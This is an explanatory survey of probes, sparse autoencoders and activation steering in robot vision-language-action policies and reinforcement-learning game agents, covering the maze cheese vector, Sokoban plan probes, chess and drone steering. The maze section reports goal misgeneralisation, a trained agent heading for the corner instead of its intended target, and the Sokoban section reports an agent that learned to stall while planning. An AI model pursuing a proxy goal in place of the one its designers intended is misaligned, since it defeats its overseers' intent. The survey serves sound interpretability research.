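# Sparse autoencoders, probes and activation steering in robot and reinforcement-learning policies

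## Robot and game policies, and the three tools applied to them

In robotics and reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. Most policies today are neural networks. A robot policy takes camera images, often with a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs arm movements; a game policy takes the screen or the board and outputs a move. These networks can perform well, but when one fails, its builders may be unable to explain why. Engineers can inspect the equations of a conventional robot controller, but Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) point out in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that engineers can do little with a learned policy except watch how it behaves.

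Interpretability research tries to explain how a network produces its outputs by examining its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer. The field developed largely through work on language models, and researchers have since applied three of its tools to robot and game policies: the linear probe, which predicts a known quantity from activations; the sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into parts that a person may be able to name; and activation steering, which edits activations to change behaviour.

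### The loop between policy and world

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes robot learning in the standard way, as a Markov decision process. At time t, the policy receives an observation of the world's state sₜ and outputs an action aₜ. A transition function T then gives the next state, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), and the cycle repeats for at most H steps. A goal test g(s) returns 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the share of rollouts that reach the goal is the success rate, the main measure in most robot experiments.

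Game agents usually learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The designer assigns a numerical reward to good outcomes, and training makes the network more likely to choose the moves that led to more reward. Most robot policies learn by imitation instead. People drive the arm by remote control while cameras record the scene, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the recorded actions.

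Each action changes the next observation, so errors can compound. If a gripper drifts a centimetre to the left, the camera records images that appear in no demonstration, and the policy's next output may be worse. Researchers therefore distinguish closed-loop tests, in which the policy's actions change what it observes next, from open-loop tests, which only compare its outputs with recorded actions. Open-loop tests are much easier to run, but a small average error in them doesn't guarantee that the policy will complete the task.

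Most robot policies plan more than one step at a time. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual compromise, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of future movements, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out part of it before the policy predicts again from new images. Carrying out more of the chunk before predicting again makes the motion smoother but the reactions slower.

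### How policies produce actions

Game agents have the simplest output. The network computes one score per move, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0 for up, down, left and right become about 71% for up and 10% for each of the others.

A robot arm needs continuous numbers that specify how far to move along three axes, how much to rotate about three axes, and how wide to open the gripper. Most interpretability work on robot policies has been on vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model pretrained on images and text from the web, called the backbone, and training it further on robot demonstrations. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), most backbones have between 2 and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and what developers attach to them varies.

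*OpenVLA* (2024) represents actions as tokens, the units in which language models read and write text. It divides the usual range of each of seven action dimensions into 256 equal bins and assigns each bin a token. On a range from −1 to 1, for example, a movement of 0.30 falls in bin 166. The underlying language model, Llama 2, had only 100 spare tokens, so OpenVLA overwrites the 256 tokens that Llama 2 used least. The network then predicts the next action token in the same way that it previously predicted the next piece of a word.

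Binning works badly for fast, dexterous control. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to reproduce a smooth curve sampled at 25 to 800 points. With binning, the error climbed steeply as the sampling rate rose, until the network merely copied the first value. At high rates each token nearly repeats the one before, so predicting it teaches the network almost nothing. *FAST* therefore compresses the chunk first. A discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG images, rewrites each dimension's movement as a sum of slow and fast waves, and rounding drops the negligible ones. Byte-pair encoding, a compression method common in language modelling, then merges frequent combinations into single tokens. The VLA trained this way, π0-FAST, still outputs tokens, but one token may mix several dimensions of movement and span the whole chunk, so it has no translation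 like "move left a little".

Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, made OpenVLA-OFT by replacing OpenVLA's output layer, which produced action tokens, with a small network that maps the final activations straight to continuous actions. They trained it by direct regression, minimising the average absolute difference from the demonstrated actions (the L1 loss). The model produces a chunk of eight steps in a single pass. Average success on the simulated LIBERO tasks rose from 76.5% to 97.1%, and the model generated actions 26 times faster.

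Regression returns one answer per observation, which is awkward when demonstrators did different things in the same situation. Chi and colleagues use the example of a T-shaped block that the arm can approach from the left or from the right; a policy that splits the difference may do neither properly. Their Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and refines them. At step k a network estimates the noise ε in the current draft Aᵏ, given the observation O, and the policy subtracts a portion of that estimate:

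Aᵏ⁻¹ = c(Aᵏ − γ·ε(O, Aᵏ, k) + n)

The designer sets the constants c and γ in advance, and n is a small amount of fresh noise. Different random starts lead to different plans, and each rollout stays on one side.

Flow matching also generates actions from noise, but along a straighter path. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) mixes a demonstrated action chunk A with noise ε as τA + (1 − τ)ε, for τ between 0 and 1, and trains the network to predict the velocity that carries the mixture from pure noise at τ = 0 to the action at τ = 1. To act, the policy draws noise and takes ten steps of size 0.1 along the predicted velocity. If the noise for one joint is −0.4 and the right value is 0.6, the ideal velocity is 1.0 and each step adds 0.1.

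A separate, smaller network, the action expert, does this work. In π0 the backbone has 3 billion parameters and the expert has 300 million. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained its successor, π0.5, in two stages, first on FAST tokens and then with a new flow-matching expert, so its backbone has learned to produce action tokens even though an expert now controls the arm. Papers on these models still use "token" for each slot in the sequence that enters the expert, although these slots hold continuous numbers and don't correspond to words. For a single chunk, ten refinement steps produce ten different activations at the same layer and position, so researchers have to choose which of them to read or edit.

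### LIBERO and DROID

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark of 130 tasks for one robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations per task. Liu and colleagues built three suites of ten tasks that each vary only the position of the object (LIBERO-Spatial), the object itself (LIBERO-Object), or what to do with a fixed set of objects (LIBERO-Goal). The remaining 100 tasks mix these variations, and ten long ones form LIBERO-Long. The usual evaluation runs each task in these four suites 50 times, for 2,000 rollouts.

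High scores on LIBERO have lost much of their meaning. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) built a policy without any training. It finds the recorded frames most similar to the current one and outputs a weighted average of the movements that followed them. This lookup succeeded in 91.7% of rollouts, compared with 97.7% for π0.5 and 90.6% for π0-FAST. When the researchers changed conditions such as camera angle, layout and wording, the lookup's success rate fell by 9.3 percentage points, π0.5's by 12.2 and π0-FAST's by 64.8. On the harsher test in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), models that had scored above 90% fell to 0%, and some made the same grasping motion even after the target object was replaced with an irrelevant one.

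Neither result proves that VLAs work by lookup, and π0.5 keeps a lead. But a policy can evidently score above 90% on LIBERO without any general notion of "bowl" or "left of". A researcher who finds a tidy internal feature in a LIBERO policy therefore has to check whether it represents a concept or a memorized movement.

DROID is a dataset of 76,000 real robot demonstrations, about 350 hours in total (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024). Over twelve months, 50 people at 13 institutions recorded them in 564 scenes, operating identical robot arms. The reported 86 tasks are the distinct verbs in the instructions. Data this varied is hard to fit. *OpenVLA* reports that its developers mixed some DROID data into training, but accuracy on it stayed low and they removed it for the last third of training. DROID is also the name of the shared robot setup, which other groups now use for experiments.

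### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a simple formula can extract a given quantity from an activation. The researcher collects activations a and known values y, such as the height of the gripper, and fits weights w and an offset b so that w·a + b comes close to y. If the activation is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (0.1, 0.2, 0.4) and the offset is 0.1, the estimate is 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 metres. For a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether the gripper is closed, a further function converts the same sum into a probability. Researchers often score probes by R² on data held back from fitting, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

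A good probe score shows that the activations contain the information. Testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention. The researcher can remove each activation's component along the direction defined by the probe's weights w and see whether the behaviour changes. Grant and colleagues check their probes for robot actions in this way.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, treats features of the input as directions in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks represent concepts as directions, and that the strength of a concept is how far the activation extends along its direction. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a network appears to need far more concepts than that. Through superposition, the network represents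 more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. The colours are placed at equal angles round a circle, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). Each colour's reading is the dot product of the activation with that colour's direction, or zero if the product is negative. For pure red, the dot product is 1 with red and −0.5 with each of the others, so only red gets a nonzero reading. When red and green are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and each colour's reading is 0.5, half its true value, because the two interfere.

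The scheme works as long as few features are active at once, which is what "sparse" means here. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that for a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number of features active at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the overlapping directions from activations alone, without labels. An encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds x from that list. In the TopK version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the equations are

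z = TopK(E(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b

where E and D are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, L = ‖x − x̂‖². Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary. Earlier designs kept every positive value and added a penalty on their sum, which also shrank the values that ought to stay large; TopK has no need of the penalty.

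For example, suppose the three colours are the columns of D and the rows of E, with b = 0, k = 1 and input x = (2, 0.2). The encoder computes 2.0 for red, −0.83 for green and −1.17 for blue, and keeps only the red value. The decoder returns (2, 0), so the loss is 0.2² = 0.04. A person adds the label "red" afterwards by looking at the inputs on which that feature is strongest.

Low reconstruction error can also make an SAE look better than it is. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the reconstructions in place of the real activations. The SAE scored 98.2% on a common measure, which is the share of the damage from zeroing the activations that the SAE avoids. By the measure they prefer, GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

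Confidence in SAEs fell in language-model research during 2025 and 2026. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, still calls them a core tool, but notes that comparisons with supervised baselines have put their quality in question; where labels exist, simple probes on the raw activations do about as well. Chanin audits SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAE designs. Two of its measures delete features and record the effect on a probe. At some settings, both scores fell as training went on, so they would rank an untrained SAE best. Most of the other measures were noisier than the field had assumed. On four similar SAE variants, only seven of 34 scores separated the variants with any confidence. Researchers are still proposing new designs. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, gives each feature its own timescale. Given these doubts, SAE results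 on robot policies need a plain probe for comparison.

### Steering and patching

Activation steering changes a network's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The researcher picks a vector v and a strength α, and replaces the activation a with a + αv. A common choice for v is the difference between two averages, for instance the average activation during fast movements minus the average during slow ones. If those averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v = (2, 0). With α = 0.5, the activation (1, 2) becomes (2, 2). With α = −0.5, it becomes (0, 2), which is a push towards slow movement.

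A probe's weights or a column of an SAE's decoder can also serve as v. With an SAE, it is wise to keep the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) describe how in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*: compute the error e = x − x̂, change the chosen entry of z, decode, and add e back. In the colour example, e is (0, 0.2). Changing red from 2 to 0 gives (0, 0.2), so the edit removes red and leaves the rest unchanged.

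Activation patching copies activations at chosen layers and positions from one run of a network into another. If the second run then behaves like the first, those activations carry the information that made the two runs behave differently.

### What the tools take for granted

A researcher can name a feature in a language model by collecting the passages on which it is active and looking for what they have in common. Another way is to have a second model write a label, then test whether the label predicts where the feature is active in new text. Even with text to read, the labels can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the looser explanation "stop" scored highly.

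A flow-matching expert has no vocabulary from which to name its features, and OpenVLA's action tokens replaced some of the words in its vocabulary. Work on vision models suggests that features can be named without one. Stevens and colleagues name a feature from the image patches that activate it most, then suppress it to test the name. They also show how easily such names can be wrong. In the vision model DINOv2, they found a feature that was active on pictures of Brazil, but the images in a standard collection that activated it most showed lamps. For a robot, the equivalent evidence is video of rollouts, in which object, place, motion and timing tend to change together. A label based on these clips is therefore a weak hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the feature.

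Probes, SAE dictionaries and steering vectors also assume the linear representation hypothesis, treating each concept as one direction with a strength along it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that some features with a clear meaning have a more complicated geometry than a single line. Some movement features may be like this. For example, a wrist's angle returns to its start after a full turn, and a circle takes two dimensions.

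SAEs are also harder to check on robot policies than on language models. Gao and colleagues could test their SAEs on 61 labelled text datasets, and the most reliable measure in Chanin's audit uses 113. Inserting a reconstruction and scoring next-word prediction requires only stored text. The corresponding test of a robot policy is closed-loop and takes 2,000 rollouts per configuration under the usual LIBERO protocol. On a real arm, somebody usually has to reset the table between attempts. Reconstruction error is a poor substitute for these tests, since Grant and colleagues trained SAEs that rebuilt a policy's activations accurately by the usual measure and still ruined its rollouts.

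## A maze-solving network steered by adding and subtracting activations

Experiments on game agents avoid most of this expense because a simulator can replay the same maze any number of times, or remove one object and leave everything else unchanged. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used a simulator in this way to redirect a trained network by adding and subtracting activations. Researchers have since applied related methods to chess networks and drones.

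### Cheese or corner

The network moves a mouse through a randomly generated maze towards a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained it, along with 14 others, for an earlier study. Each network was trained by reinforcement learning on 100,000 mazes over 200 million time steps. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. For network n, the cheese was always in the top-right n × n squares. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the n = 5 network, which has 3.5 million parameters. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying still.

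In those training mazes, a mouse that heads for the top-right corner ends up close to the cheese, so the rewards were nearly the same for either destination. Once the cheese could lie anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner instead. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent still navigates well in an unfamiliar setting, but towards something its designers did not intend. The mouse's behaviour depended on how widely the cheese was spread in training. Turner (2023), in *Maze-solving agents*, reports that the n = 1 network, trained with the cheese always in the corner itself, never went out of its way to reach it.

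Mini and colleagues checked whether the n = 5 network's choices were predictable. They kept 5,239 runs in mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The three were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those same two points. The effect of the last is odd, because a mouse can't walk through walls and the best policy would depend on steps alone. The team is less sure of this effect than of the effect of steps, since the two distances are strongly correlated.

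*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the study of goal generalisation to agents from over 100 training pipelines. It tests each agent in more than 250 unfamiliar environments and proposes a method for predicting an agent's behaviour in them from its training.

### Channels that track the cheese

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that shows where the filter responds. Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. They moved the cheese, looked at the channels, and picked out eleven whose positive values moved with it. In channel 55, for example, the values are around 0.6 at the cheese and around −0.2 elsewhere.

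Picking channels by eye is a weak method, so the team tested the selection with a form of activation patching. They ran the network on a second maze, copied the activations of the eleven channels into the run on the first, and checked whether the most probable move at the decision square changed. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, even if the walls differ. Over 200 mazes, this changed the move in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the cheese was elsewhere in the second maze.

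Another measure gives weaker support. Averaged over the open squares of 30 mazes, copying shifted the action probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when it was in a random place. For eleven other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. The chosen channels seem to depend on the cheese, but about 70% of their effect remains when the cheese is in the same place. The team suspects it picked unusually influential channels. Averaging over all squares may also hide large changes at a few important ones.

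Next they wrote a false cheese position into the network. They set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this more widely, the team removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. They scored each edit by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 for the edit to channel 55, and 0.695 when they set one activation to 1.0 in each of the eleven channels. At 0.695 per move, the mouse has about a 3% chance of walking ten squares without deviating. The edits worked worst on squares far from the route between the mouse's starting point, at the bottom left, and the top-right corner. Real cheese on the target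 square worked better than any edit, so the network presumably also tracks cheese through channels that the team didn't find.

### The cheese vector

The team had found a cruder intervention before it found the channels. It is a steering vector built from just two runs of the network. They placed the mouse at its starting square, ran the network once with the cheese in the picture and once without, and subtracted:

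v = A(cheese, start) − A(no cheese, start)

Here A stands for all 32,768 activations at the layer. They then subtracted v from the network's activations at every step in that maze.

The result is trivial at the starting square, because A(cheese, start) − v is exactly A(no cheese, start). At another square s, A(cheese, s) − v equals A(no cheese, s) only if the cheese contributes the same amount wherever the mouse is. This is plausible because, halfway through a convolutional network, an object affects only the activations within a limited distance of it, so a mouse some way off should hardly alter the cheese's contribution.

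After the edit, the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03 over 100 mazes. In some mazes the edited network behaved just as it did with no cheese in the picture, though in a few it did not. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) report in an online post with the same title as the paper that, as a control, they added random numbers of similar size, and the policy became incoherent.

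Adding v had almost no effect, which is hard to explain if v represents a general motivation to seek cheese. Grietzer proposed that v instead represents the presence of cheese at one location. Subtracting v would then remove that signal, while adding it would only signal cheese that the network has already detected. However, Turner found a maze where adding v did increase cheese-seeking in the n = 6 network.

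Turner also ran the subtraction on the other networks. It worked on every network that went out of its way for cheese, although the n = 2 network rarely did so and the n = 14 result was less clean.

### The top-right vector

Turner then looked for another vector, to see whether the trick worked only for cheese. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse heads for the top right more strongly when open squares reach all the way into the corner. So Turner took a maze, opened a corridor to the extreme corner, ran the network on both versions with the mouse at the start, and subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. (The formula in the paper's main text has the mazes in the opposite order, but its appendix gives this one.)

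In one test maze, the unedited mouse ended up in a dead end well below the top-right corner. Adding the top-right vector with a coefficient of 0.5 changed little, but a coefficient of 1 sent the mouse to the corner. Coefficients of 5 and 10 had little further effect, and at 20 the network favoured moves down and left. In small mazes the vector often had less effect, and sometimes none. Subtracting it didn't make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner could not say why.

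When Mini and colleagues added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They were surprised that the edits didn't interfere, but this is less surprising if each edit mostly changes its own region of the 16 × 16 grid.

### Why the cheese vector rarely transfers

A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese lies within about two squares of its original position. When Turner, Mini and colleagues applied a vector from one maze to another with different walls but the cheese in the same spot, the mouse ignored the cheese. The same vector had no effect in a maze with the cheese elsewhere.

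A simplified channel 55 with four cells in a row shows why. With the cheese at the second cell, the values are (−0.2, 0.6, −0.2, −0.2). Without cheese all four are −0.2, so v = (0, 0.8, 0, 0). If the cheese is instead at the fourth cell, subtracting v gives (−0.2, −1.0, −0.2, 0.6), which leaves the 0.6 that marks the cheese unchanged. This also fits the tolerance of two squares, because the full maze grid is 25 squares wide and the channel is 16 cells wide, so two squares are little more than one cell.

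The cheese vector is a direction in activation space, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts, but it represents roughly "cheese at this location", so each location needs its own vector. If the network has a general representation of cheese, the channels that respond encode it, and the cell that responds encodes the position. Researchers can aim the edit to channel 55 because they choose the cell each time. A vector computed from one scene fixes both the channel and the cell, which could also cause trouble in robots, where activations may be tied to workspace coordinates.

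The top-right vector often transfers between mazes. One from a test maze sent the mouse to the corner of a second maze, and in a third it pushed the mouse up and then right, though not quite to the corner. Mini and colleagues suggest that the vector raises the priority of reaching the corner, which would be a more general concept. But the corner, unlike the cheese, is in about the same place in all mazes of similar size, so a vector that encoded only a location would transfer too. One of Turner's failed transfers is evidence for a location code. The environment pads small mazes with walls, which puts their top-right corner nearer the middle of the picture. When Turner added a vector from a small maze to runs in a large one, the mouse went to the middle. This evidence all comes from plots of individual mazes, so it doesn't show how often transfer succeeds.

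A commenter on the original post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that changing where the mouse "thinks" the cheese is does change its cheese-seeking motivation, because "motivation" is shorthand for whatever computation draws the mouse to a target that tracks the cheese. On that definition, the disagreement is mostly about wording. Still, the edits could hide the cheese or move its apparent position, but in the n = 5 network the cheese vector did not strengthen the pull of the real cheese.

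### Later work on the maze network and other agents

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examines the last convolutional layer of the same network, where some channels correspond to moves instead of places. Channel 121 tends to be high when the path to the cheese leads up. In unfamiliar mazes where it was high, the mouse went up 95% of the time, but the cheese was usually elsewhere. Editing the channel raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found cheese in the bottom-right corner from 40% to 52%. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) also observed the pull towards the corner in a maze without cheese. In the layers they inspected, they found no channel active only at the cheese, though they too were judging by eye and may not have looked at the same layer as Mini and colleagues.

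Researchers also applied the idea to language models. After seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes, Turner gave 60% odds that similar arithmetic could change a language model's values, and later argued that the maze work deserved more credit for the growth of activation steering. Subramani and colleagues had extracted steering vectors from language models in 2022, before the maze work.

Larger game agents are harder to study this way. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, examined VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters. They removed the outputs of single attention heads, the components that gather information from recent frames, and found that this affected the agent's actions only when it was already uncertain what to do. A contrast like the one behind the cheese vector would also be hard to make for VPT. A researcher can delete cheese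 from a maze and change nothing else, but Jucys and colleagues report that it is hard to recreate slight variations of one situation for an agent that samples its actions at random. One odd behaviour appeared on their first try but took more than 500 episodes to reproduce.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, identify a more basic limit. They trained a small network to reach a goal by either of two routes, then tried to make it prefer the upper one, which it took with probability 0.43. They averaged the activations from successful runs along each route and added the difference, after which the probability was 0.41. The network has no memory, so at the fork its activation is the same whichever route it will take, and the difference is zero. Averaging over whole runs gives a nonzero vector, but it reflects the squares the agent reaches after choosing. The cheese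 vector avoids this problem because its two activations come from different pictures. This also restricts the method to things a researcher can add to or remove from the picture, which excludes a preference between two routes.

Their solution starts from the actions. For each action a that the agent took on observation o, they compute the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the activation h, which is the direction that makes the action more likely. They weight each gradient by how well the run went on from there and take the average:

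v = E[(G − b) ∇ₕ log π(a | o)]

G is the score that the run earned under the new preference from that step on, and b is a baseline that reduces noise. Adding v raised the probability of the upper route to 0.82, compared with 0.86 for retraining the weights. The comparison with the contrast-based methods isn't quite even, because the new method edits two layers and they edit only one, but their difference at the fork would still be zero if they edited a second. Vectors for a chess network can be combined, as the maze vectors can. Poupart and colleagues fitted one vector each for forks, pins and skewers, using 40 puzzles per tactic. Together, the three vectors improved the log-likelihood of the correct move by 0.80, compared with 0.40 for a single vector used on the tactic it was fitted to.

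Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Activation Editing*, replaced the fixed vector with an edit that depends on the situation. Their policy, trained by reinforcement learning, flies small drones among obstacles. At each step a classifier reads the policy's activations, and if it flags danger repeatedly, another network replaces the current activation with its predicted value a few steps later on the way to a crash. This is meant to make the policy respond as if the obstacle were closer and swerve earlier. Total collisions fell by nearly 90% across 2,600 simulated scenarios, all chosen because the unedited policy crashed in them. In a deterministic simulator, almost any disturbance might avert some of those crashes, but the method also beat the other edits the researchers tried, which selection alone would not explain.

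*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) uses a second trained policy to decide at every step how to edit selected sparse-autoencoder features of a frozen multi-robot controller. The second policy's inputs include the robot's estimated state and information about neighbouring robots, so the edit can change as the robots move, whereas the cheese vector stayed the same at every step.

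## Plans and rules read from the activations of game-playing agents

The edits to the maze network changed where the cheese appeared to be or pushed the mouse towards a corner, but they did not show whether the network plans a route before the mouse sets off. Researchers have looked for such plans in agents that play Sokoban and in a chess network.

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Programs for such puzzles often contain a model of the game, like the transition function T described earlier, and use it to try out moves before making one. A model-free agent has no such component. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether such an agent can learn to plan anyway. They count an agent as planning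 if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result.

Their agent follows a 2019 design by Guez and colleagues, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that carries a memory from one move to the next. The memory has three layers, each an 8 × 8 grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square. Before every move, the network updates the memory three times, and each update is called a tick. DRC agents solve more levels when they get extra ticks, which suggests planning, although learned rules of thumb might produce the same effect.

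### Two concepts for each square

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of predictions about single squares, and probed for two of them:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto the square later in the episode and, if so, from which direction it will arrive next time.
- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction it will push the next one.

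Each concept has five classes: up, down, left, right and never. The labels come from the agent's later behaviour, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode ended. A square's label can also change during play. If the agent is going to push a single box to the right across a square, the label is "right" until that push and "never" afterwards.

The main probe reads the 32 numbers at one square and computes a score for each of five classes, using 160 weights. A larger probe reads the 3 × 3 patch around the square. Most squares are labelled "never", so the researchers scored the probes by macro F1, which averages a measure of accuracy equally over the classes. If 80% of squares were "never", a probe that always answered "never" would be right 80% of the time but have a macro F1 of about 0.18.

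At every layer, the probes did far better than baseline probes that received the raw board. Widening the view to 3 × 3 squares helped the baseline a lot but barely helped the main probe, so the memory seems to store its prediction about a square at that square. The baseline is weak, because the contents of one square, or even nine, reveal little about whether a box will cross that square. Still, beating it shows that the network has gathered information from elsewhere on the board.

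In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent and tested similar probes on hard levels. The F1 score was 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions. The box probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

### How the decoded plan forms

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly joined into paths from boxes to targets. The paths had some gaps and errors, more of them in the agent's route than in the boxes' routes. Over successive ticks, several paths grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, much as in bidirectional search. In one level, the first decoded plan was to push a box down into a corridor towards the central target. This route was short, but the box would have blocked the corridor and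 cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that left the level solvable.

These are selected examples from hand-built levels. To measure the effect of extra ticks, the researchers held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which added 15 ticks, and ran the probes after each one. The F1 score rose with the number of ticks, meaning the decoded plan matched the agent's later moves more closely. Among copies of the network saved during training, those with more accurate probes gained more from the five extra steps. This correlation is weaker evidence, because many abilities improve together during training.

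Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The F1 score of the decoded plan rose by 0.96 points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at matched moments outside them. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned to stall while its plan was still poor.

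### Writing a different plan into the agent

The probe scores leave open whether the agent uses these predictions. It usually takes short routes, for example, so a probe could predict its path from any activation that encodes which route is short, even if the network chose its moves in some other way. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the activations and left the board alone. To make the memory g at square (x, y) represent class k, they added the probe's weight vector for that class:

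g′ = g + wₖ

They built 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push one box to its target by a short or a long route. Rotations and reflections turned each set into 200 levels. The unedited agent takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector to squares on the short route at every step, and a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had made that first move. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size. The success rates, in percent, were:

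| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

This is much stronger evidence than the probe scores. The board was the same with and without the edit and still favoured the short route, so the edit must have caused the change in behaviour. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the plan decoded after the edit also follows the long route, although they edited only its first square. The random vectors worked surprisingly often on the agent's route, though with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points across five attempts. Some disturbances evidently push the agent off the short route whatever they represent. The result is clearest for boxes at layer 3, where the random vectors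 almost never worked.

### Harder levels and single channels

Levels with two obvious routes make an easy test. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues edited single moves in hard levels, where they needed a more precise edit than adding wₖ to see an effect. They raised the probe's score for the desired direction to a fixed value α and set the scores for the other classes to zero. For activation h and probe weights p, the first part is

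h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

If h = (1, 3), p = (2, 0) and α = 30, the score h·p is 2. The edit adds 28 × (2, 0)/4 = (14, 0), and the score becomes 30. With this kind of edit, a box moved in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. The agent often resisted pushes that would have left a box stuck against a wall. The rate was 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. For the agent-direction probe, the two rates were 7.1% and 20.7%.

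The low agent-direction figures look inconsistent with the 90% or more in the hand-built levels. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, suggest that this is because the activations for the agent's own route affect its moves only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test didn't exclude moves made while pushing. In the hand-built levels, the agent was walking to the boxes rather than pushing them.

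The same paper also uses a simpler method than probes. The researchers inspected all 96 channels of the agent's hidden state, a second grid of numbers alongside the memory, and found that single channels store the plan. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. They labelled 59 channels as carrying paths and could not interpret 21 of the other 37. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, to match the count, still cut it by 41.3%.

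They conclude that probes find a representation that predicts behaviour but doesn't cause it, because a probe also puts weight on channels that only correlate with the plan. Their results support this more clearly for agent moves than for box moves. For agent moves, editing the channels directly succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. For box moves, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, with overlapping error margins.

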